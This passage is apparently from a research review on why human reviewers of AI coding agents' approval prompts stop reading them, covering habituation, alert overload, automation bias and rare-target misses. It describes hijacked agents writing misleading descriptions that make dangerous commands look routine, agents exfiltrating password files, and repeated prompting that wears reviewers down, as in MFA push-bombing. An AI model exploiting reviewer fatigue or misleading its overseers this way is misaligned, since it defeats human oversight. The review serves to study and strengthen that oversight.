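Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during 2025. They tried to separate the effect of reviewing experience from that of better agents by checking whether a reviewer's approvals depended more on the number of reviews they had done or on the date. The number of reviews mattered more, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. However, each person's review count rises over time, and half of the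 reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews, so the data can't separate the two effects well. The code changes had not become smaller, which makes it less likely that reviewers were simply getting easier work.

These reviewers therefore clearly approved more as they gained experience, but it has not been established that they missed more faults. Testing that would require counting the faults in the changes they approved early on and in those they approved later.

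### What developers say about their own reviewing

Developers take approving an agent's actions less seriously than approving its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

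This leaves a gap, because some dangerous actions don't show up in the code. An agent that reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere may still deliver a flawless program. Without close review, about a fifth of the developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files, and more than a third often let them access the internet or connected services.

Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review actions more carefully. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who worked on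 safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey doesn't show why, and its volunteers are not a representative sample, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about agents will make them read the approval prompts.

Interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest some obstacles to careful review. One practitioner who did read each request called it "exhausting". Another said that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third described abandoning review altogether three hours before a deadline. Only the first is clearly fatigue. Someone who stops reading because of a deadline may do so at the first prompt of the day.

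In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant it full administrative control of the machine. These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command. Perhaps the testers cared less than they would have at work. Or perhaps people do check such requests more carefully when they notice them, but stop noticing them after a long run of harmless prompts.

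Preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues with 12 regular AI users support the second possibility. Some knowingly chose not to check low-stakes work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including one who noticed when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another interviewee checked the system's work at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

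## Why do people stop reading requests that keep coming?

People can stop reading requests because familiar prompts hold less attention, because too many arrive for the time available, or because most turn out not to matter. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software and hospitals, where researchers have studied the problem longer than they have with AI agents. In the most useful experiment, people saw only about five permission requests a day, yet over three weeks the share of forbidden requests they refused fell from 87% to 55%. Changing the look of the requests prevented about two-thirds of that fall.

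### Consent dialogs

Some of the habit forms before the first prompt appears. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying the politeness of the request and the wording of the buttons, among other things. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary both made people less likely to consent. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal notice that appears before a program installs.

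Böhme and Köpsell think that politeness persuaded some people but that automatic responses to a familiar format mattered more. Their experiment compared versions of a dialog and did not follow people over time, so it can't show how fast the habit formed or whether a break would weaken it.

Besides habit, people may stop reading because they feel they have to accept. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that someone who declines a licence can't use the software, so they have little reason to spend time reading it. A user who needs the agent to finish a task may feel the same about an approval prompt.

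### How fast attention falls, and whether it recovers

A group at Brigham Young University, including Bonnie Anderson and Anthony Vance, has measured habituation with brain scans and eye tracking. Their early studies each covered a single session. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people once a day for five days. In each session, participants looked at 260 images of security warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each, and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty appeared as often but looked different each time, for example with a red background, an added symbol or an animation.

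The researchers counted fixations, the times people's eyes came to rest on a point of a warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each further viewing reduced it by about 0.25. Overnight it recovered by 0.37, roughly half of what it had lost over the previous day's four viewings. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, though not significantly before the last session. For the warnings that changed, fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day.

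Rating warnings in a scanner is very different from deciding whether to obey one, so the same team ran a second experiment in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students had to install and rank three apps from an app store that they believed was unconnected to the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had already passed a quiz on this rule.

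The students saw an average of 4.7 permission requests per weekday, and more than a third of all requests contained a forbidden permission. The share of forbidden requests refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose requests always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose requests kept changing appearance.

A break seemed to help. The odds that a student would refuse a forbidden request were about 2.2 times as high after a gap of a day or more. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fivefold increase.

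The difference between the two groups is the best available evidence that an unchanging appearance itself reduces scrutiny. Both groups had the same task, the same rule and the same mix of safe and forbidden permissions, so they had equal reason to read the requests. But the apps were safe, and nothing bad happened to students who broke the rule. Some may have decided that breaking it didn't matter, which could explain why refusals fell even in the group whose requests kept changing.

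Changing the appearance also took continual work. The researchers prepared 16 designs and switched to a different set of four every four days. By the end, students still accepted about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

People who have grown used to a dialog may not notice when its text changes. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. In Anthropic's test of coding-agent users, the organisers similarly changed only the text of a familiar prompt.

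### Harmless notices and dangerous look-alikes

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. The brain compares each new stimulus with a stored model of earlier ones, and responds less when the two match. If a security warning closely resembles routine notices, it may match the model formed from them. Psychologists call this *generalisation*.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue". At one point a security warning appeared instead. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score notices, and the others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notices. The percentages below are calculated from the odds the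 researchers report.

| Security warning | Similar to the score notice? | Accepted before any notices | Accepted after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website wants the user's location | Very | About 25% | About 46% |
| Website wants to install a browser extension | Fairly | About 25% | About 39% |
| Browser is about to save a program | No | About 3% | About 3% |
| Browser is about to open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | About 13% | About 8% |

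The score notices made people more likely to accept the two warnings that looked like the notices. The small apparent improvement for spreadsheets could be due to chance.

Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, as a test for general tiredness. They responded to it about as quickly after 14 notices as before any, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result. But practice might explain it, because participants had learned where to click, and the warnings that looked like the notices had buttons in similar places.

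The whole pattern is also hard to attribute to appearance, because the four warnings described different dangers and people were already much more reluctant to save an unexpected program than to share their location. After the notices, people reacted faster to the program warning, but the speedup was about half that for the location warning, and they did not accept it more often.

Later work by the same group supports the main finding. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a journal article with the same title as the Batman study, reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications again spread to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different way of responding. The article adds that habituation may spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification, so teaching reviewers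 to recognise dangerous requests may not be enough.

Coding agents make this kind of spread more likely because a request to run the test suite usually appears in the same box, with the same answer choices, as a request to delete a folder. Each time reviewers approve a harmless request, they also practice approving a dangerous one. A product could make dangerous requests look different, but only if it can identify them.

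### Browser warnings

People don't ignore all warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million warnings during everyday browsing in spring and early summer 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
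| Site may be trying to steal personal details | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. Many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, while nearly all warnings in the other two categories were correct.

The number of warnings each person saw explains little of this difference. Dividing Chrome's totals by the number of browsers affected gives an average of 2.8 malicious-software warnings and 3.7 certificate warnings per browser in about five weeks, yet users were three times as likely to bypass a certificate warning as a malicious-software warning. The difference in accuracy fits this result better, but the warnings also differed in wording and design, and some users will have seen far more than the average.

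Chrome users' responses to certificate warnings show some evidence of fatigue. The most common kind of warning, for certificates from an issuer the browser did not trust, made up 56% of the total. Users bypassed 81.8% of these, and about half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings. Users bypassed 57.4% of those, and about half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

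Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue from the most frequent warning. Another possible explanation is that this warning was also the most often false. A related explanation is that untrusted certificates mostly belong to unimportant sites. Akhawe and Felt argue against it because the kind of error made little difference in Firefox. But the Firefox figures cover only people who had already clicked past the first warning, and they had probably made up their minds. The data also combine all users, so they can't show whether any one person's attention fell over time or recovered after a break.

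Bypassing a certificate warning in Firefox took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. An extra confirmation step in an approval gate may therefore achieve little once someone has decided to proceed.

Technical skill did not reliably protect people. In Firefox, Linux users bypassed 34.8% of warnings about sites that steal personal details, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every type of warning, but it is a reason not to assume that developers, who make up most of the reviewers of coding agents, will be unusually careful.

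### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital software often interrupts doctors as they prescribe a drug, for example to warn that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. A 2006 review found override rates between 49% and 96%. As with approvals, a high rate doesn't necessarily mean doctors are careless, since many overrides are correct.

More recent studies find that alerts still often fail to help. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies that examined alerts from patients' monitors, and 30 of those studies found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. Users of coding agents do something similar when they turn off permission checks.

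*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. If the cause was overload, clinicians would lack the time or attention to pick out the useful alerts, so they should accept a smaller share when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If the cause was desensitisation, which is close to habituation, a newly introduced alert should get its best response early and then lose effect with repeated exposure.

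The records covered about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

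Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Ancker and colleagues therefore found support for overload but none for desensitisation.

That second conclusion is less secure than the first. Six reminders are few, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 a year. If habituation spreads between prompts that look alike, these clinicians could have been habituated to a new reminder before they first saw it. An earlier study that the paper cites found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

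Doctors may also accept a smaller share of reminders as the number grows even if they read every one. A doctor who has time to act on only one reminder per visit will accept 50% of them when there are two and 25% when there are four. Likewise, a doctor who has considered a reminder and rejected it has little reason to reconsider when it reappears. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. The records don't show whether clinicians were standing by an earlier decision or overriding automatically.

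Other evidence for overload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public-health messages in which each additional message per week lowered by 41% the odds that recipients remembered a message's contents. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Busier or more difficult wards might explain both results. The 2006 review of override rates, however, found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

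Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate without making anyone more attentive. In one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before staff removed irrelevant ones, and 86% afterward. Suppose the hospital removed 50 of every 100 alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those 50. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without treating any of them differently. The removal would still have saved them time. To find out whether it also made them more careful, the hospital would need to check how they responded to the alerts that mattered.

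### Three explanations and their predictions

These studies suggest three reasons people stop reading. They may become habituated to the prompts, they may be overloaded with more prompts than they have time to evaluate, or they may rationally conclude that reading is not worth the effort because the prompts usually don't matter.

Ancker and colleagues' definition of overload includes part of the third explanation, because they counted uninformative alerts as a source of overload. The two are still distinct, since someone with plenty of time might ignore an unreliable alarm and someone with too little time might miss a reliable one. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described ignoring alerts without any fatigue, because the hospital's records system gave no effective alerts and staff therefore did not rely on them.

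The three explanations predict different results when prompts become fewer, more varied or more accurate. An approval gate's prompts are more accurate when a larger share of them concern dangerous actions.

| Explanation | Fewer prompts | More varied prompts | More accurate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls more slowly and partly recovers during breaks | Attention lasts longer | Little change while the prompts look the same and approving them has no visible consequence |
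| Overload | People examine each prompt more closely | No benefit, and possibly more effort | Helps only if the total also falls |
| Rational response | No change if the same share is dangerous | No change | People read more once they notice the improvement |

No single explanation accounts for all the results. Only habituation predicts what happened in the app-store experiment, where varying the appearance of requests helped even though their number and the share that were forbidden stayed the same. The browser data suggest that people respond rationally, because they heeded accurate warnings far more often than unreliable ones. The trial of public-health messages is the clearest evidence for overload.

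The fall in catch rates during Anthropic's coding sessions fits all three explanations. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen the same box many times, had been reviewing prompts for longer, and had gathered more evidence that the prompts were harmless.

A rational reviewer might stop reading because catching a dangerous request can take longer than repairing the damage it would have done. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, each takes ten seconds to read, and a careful reader catches half of the dangerous ones. The reviewer then reads an average of 2,000 requests, which takes about five and a half hours, for every dangerous one caught. That is a good use of time if the request would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if the damage would have taken an hour to repair.

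Reviewers rarely know how common dangerous requests are, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. Even if 1 request in 100 were dangerous, about 13% of reviewers would see no dangerous request among their first 200. Others would approve one without ever learning of it. Reviewers may also consider only their own time, although their employer or customers bear most of the loss from a bad approval.

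Removing harmless prompts is the only change that should help under all three explanations. People would see fewer prompts and fewer repetitions, and a larger share of the remaining prompts would be dangerous. Capping the number of prompts without regard to risk would relieve overload but give a rational reviewer no more reason to read them. Redesigning the prompts would help only with habituation.

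### How far the comparison with agents holds

Approval prompts are frequent, mostly harmless, and similar in appearance, the same features that produced habituation in these experiments. Their text changes with each command, but that offers limited protection. In the app-store experiment, the listed permissions also changed from app to app, and students still became less careful when the design stayed the same.

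The average student in that experiment saw about 71 permission requests over three weeks. A busy coding session with an agent can exceed that in an afternoon, so a reviewer's attention may fall within hours instead of weeks. A night's rest might restore some of it, but wouldn't help the reviewer with the later prompts in a long session.

Approval prompts are less like alarms in what they mean. An alarm is false if there is no danger, but an approval request means only that an action needs permission, so a harmless one is not a mistake. Users learn, correctly, that they can infer little about an action's danger from seeing a prompt. A drug alert at least identifies the interaction that the doctor should check, while many approval prompts show only a command.

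Approval requests also differ from bedside alarms because ignoring a request only makes the agent wait, whereas ignoring an alarm leaves a patient in danger. The danger with requests comes from answering without reading, which users have a strong reason to do because an unanswered request blocks their work. Certificate warnings and drug alerts are therefore closer comparisons, since they also block what people are trying to do.

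Interruptions make careless answers more likely. In a 2016 experiment by Jenkins, Vance and colleagues, reported by Slashdot, 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were about to close a web page, 79% ignored one during a video, and 87% ignored one while transferring a confirmation code. People paid more attention at natural pauses, such as after a video. In the hospital interviews, one participant described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and dismissing an alert about something else. An agent's user may likewise have turned to other work while the agent runs. Holding non-urgent requests for a natural pause might help, but the agent would have to wait longer for answers.

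Agents also differ from alarms because an agent chooses the command and often writes the description beside it. The designers of a browser warning or a drug alert want people to notice the danger, but if an attacker has redirected an agent, both the command and the description may make a dangerous action look routine. Experiments with honest warnings can measure how quickly people stop reading, but not how well an attentive reader would resist a misleading request.

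## Why do reviewers defer to the system and miss rare dangers?

A reviewer may read a dangerous request and still approve it. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes, even when accurate evidence against it is on the same screen. In a flight simulation, students followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always right. People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a search experiment, participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

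### Following wrong advice and missing unflagged problems

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a system's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. At an approval gate, the request itself works as advice to approve, so approving a harmful request is a commission error. Omission errors can occur when a product flags some requests as risky and the reviewer assumes the rest are safe.

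Skitka measured both errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response and told them what to do. Across 100 such events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid could fail but the map and gauges could not.

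Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, but a glance at the gauges would have prevented most of the new errors. The students underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

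A reviewer at an approval gate is usually worse off than these students, because the reviewer has nothing reliable to check a one-line command against.

In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a partner, telling students that they must check every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check.

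Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka found that training reduced one kind of error by a third, which fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens when a user works on something else while an agent runs.

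Holding reviewers accountable may help, but the evidence is weak. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some that they would have to answer for their performance. Telling them this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason to distrust a reviewer's later account of what they checked.

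### Wrong advice from language models

The best recent studies involve doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician abandoned the correct answer in 17 of them (35%).

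In almost all of those 17 cases, a source seemed to support the model's answer. Physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and a physician who was already inclined to switch may have rated the citations more generously. Still, the result suggests a risk when agents attach evidence to their requests, because a reviewer may check only that a source seems relevant.

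In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This rate looks much lower than the 35% because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted the same way, the physicians in the dermatology study gave up a correct answer to wrong advice in 2% of decisions. The 35% is more informative for an approval gate because it measures how often people who were right give way when the system is wrong.

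Time pressure did not make the tissue experts give way more often, though it seemed to make their errors larger.

In both studies, the experts recorded their own judgment before they saw the AI's. Reviewers of an agent's requests usually see the proposal first, so they have no earlier answer to defend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers commit to a view before seeing the system's recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with an AI decision they see before forming an opinion. This would be practical for a few important decisions, but hardly for every command in a session.

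A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice harms judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received flawed recommendations from a language model with others who received error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. The error-free advice may have raised the first of those scores, so the gap probably overstates how much the flawed advice lowered the other group's score compared with having no AI.

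People also defer more when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At an approval gate, refusing usually takes more effort than approving, because the agent stops and the user has to work out what it should do instead.

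### Why people miss what rarely appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) ran the search experiment with the 7% and 30% miss rates, using pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners inspect. The rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the *prevalence effect*.

Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in reluctance, which suggests some weak results went unpublished and the average shift is too high.

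A simple model shows how much a change in reluctance can matter. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which we can treat as a number. For harmless requests the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for dangerous ones a bell curve centred on *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any request whose number exceeds a threshold *t*. If *b* is the base rate and missing a danger is *r* times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the best threshold is

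*t* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)/(*b* × *r*)]/*d*

Suppose *d* is 2 and the reviewer treats both mistakes as equally bad, so *r* is 1. When half of all requests are dangerous, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the dangerous requests. When 1 request in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer catches about 10% of them, despite being just as good at recognising danger.

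Catching so few dangerous requests minimizes the total number of mistakes, but it is a bad policy if one missed danger could destroy a company's data. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold returns to 1 and the reviewer again catches 84% of dangerous requests, but also refuses 16% of harmless ones. Few users would put up with that many interruptions, so reviewers need better information about each request to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones more accurately.

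The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. A user who approves a command and watches it work gets similar feedback, because each harmless approval seems to confirm the decision. A missed danger may produce no visible result. Without feedback, the shift is weaker, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, so that people start to count borderline cases as examples of whatever has become rare.

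How rare each kind of danger is may matter more than how rare danger is overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs analysed searches in a baggage-screening game with 78 prohibited items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these rarest items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like. If people who review agents' actions behave similarly, someone who regularly refuses risky deletions could still overlook the first attempt to copy a password file.

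### Hasty answers and expert searchers

Some misses are slips that people notice a moment too late. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays containing a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
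|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting their answers, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, almost as many as the first group. They had evidently seen many of these tools but had already pressed the usual "nothing there" key.

Most approval gates run a command as soon as the user approves it. A delay of a few seconds, during which the user could withdraw the approval, might catch similar slips, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who did not understand the command. Simply slowing people down may not help either, since a later experiment by Wolfe's group penalised fast answers and still found many misses.

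Experts who take their time may be less vulnerable. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity, and note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while airport screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, though its task may have been too easy to show one. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites other studies that did find the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Expertise therefore does not reliably protect reviewers, and answering a prompt within seconds is closer to screening baggage than to reading an X-ray.

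Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers doing ordinary work would also probably catch a smaller share of dangerous requests than Hossain and colleagues and Yan found. More than a third of the requests in each study were ones to refuse, while dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and this also increased false alarms. The threshold model predicts both results if the bursts make people expect more targets.

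In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, adding searches with known targets and feedback also reduced misses, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the added searches. Test requests with known dangers, mixed into an approval queue, might therefore improve reviewers' catch rates as well as measure them, mostly for the kinds of danger that the tests imitate.

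### Rarity or time on task?

*Vigilance decline* is a drop in detection the longer someone keeps watch. The prevalence effect depends on how rare the target is, so it can persist in a well-rested person. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in classic vigilance experiments are brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. A medical image, however, stays in view until the expert moves on, just as an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it.

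Tiredness and learning can look the same. A reviewer who starts a session not knowing how common dangerous requests are, and then sees 50 harmless ones, has good reason to conclude that danger is rare. The fall in catch rates during Anthropic's test sessions might therefore come partly from learning instead of tiredness. A break could help separate the two, because it should restore vigilance without changing what reviewers have learned about how rare danger is.

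### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse, or pushes people towards the easiest answer. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often again after a meal break.

The order of the cases could also explain the pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner later showed with simulations that judges could produce part of the pattern by planning their time, because favourable rulings take longer and a judge may avoid starting a long case just before a break. Both objections make it hard to say how much of the pattern was due to tiredness, though neither rules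 it out.

Later work has not confirmed the idea. Andersson and colleagues (2025) looked for decision fatigue in large-scale healthcare records and found no evidence of it (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*).

Even if the parole result is correct, it is unclear whether tired reviewers would refuse or approve more of an agent's requests. The tired judges supposedly defaulted to refusing parole, which left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing an agent's request also leaves things unchanged, but approving it takes less effort and lets the work continue.

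Most concerns about tired reviewers would still hold if decision fatigue turned out to be weak. Catch rates fell during Anthropic's sessions, whatever the cause, and automation bias and the prevalence effect can occur without tiredness. A weak effect would, however, cast doubt on the claim that deciding itself uses up some mental resource, so that a reviewer gets worse after a fixed number of decisions and recovers after eating.

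### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents does lasting damage to the overseer. They start from what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A developer who only approves an agent's work writes less code and loses track of how the program fits together. The developer's judgment is then weakest in unusual and difficult cases, where the agent is most likely to need correcting.

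The paper supports this by citing some studies that link extended AI use to weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities. In one study, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Early evidence from another suggests that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. The paper also warns that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill to check its work.

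This evidence supports only part of the argument. A developer who trusts passing tests is taking a shortcut but may still be able to read the code well. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to recognise a dangerous command. Much of the research also concerns people who use AI to do a task, while a reviewer who reads hundreds of commands might learn something from them. The paper has no experiment of its own. A direct test would measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands over several months and compare them with similar people who kept doing some of the work by hand.

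Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

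Rest helps a tired reviewer, but it doesn't restore lost skill. That takes practice, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category.

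Under the Act's original timetable, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems like those used in hiring and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Teaching people about automation bias protects only modestly against it. When Skitka taught students about it, they still followed more than a third of wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as before. An organisation could therefore train every reviewer about automation bias and still have reviewers who catch few dangers, and it would find this out only by testing them.

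## Does asking a person again after a refusal work?

Asking again can work, even when the request stays the same. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber's internal systems by sending a contractor login requests until the contractor accepted one. Such attacks are much harder when the person has to copy a number from the login screen, but an attacker can still talk someone into typing it. People who review an AI agent's requests are in a weaker position than people who receive login requests, because they often can't tell whether an action is safe, and the agent writes the explanation they read.

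### The login attack

*Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires at least two kinds of proof to log in. These can be something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a phone), or something you are (such as a fingerprint). In one common version, the user enters a password and then taps "approve" on a notification sent to their phone.

An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the same notification. If the owner refuses, the attacker can enter the password again to send another. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that attackers can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time. Security specialists call this an *MFA fatigue* attack or *push bombing*. It is the simplest form of persistence, because the attacker can't reword the prompt or argue for it on the screen.

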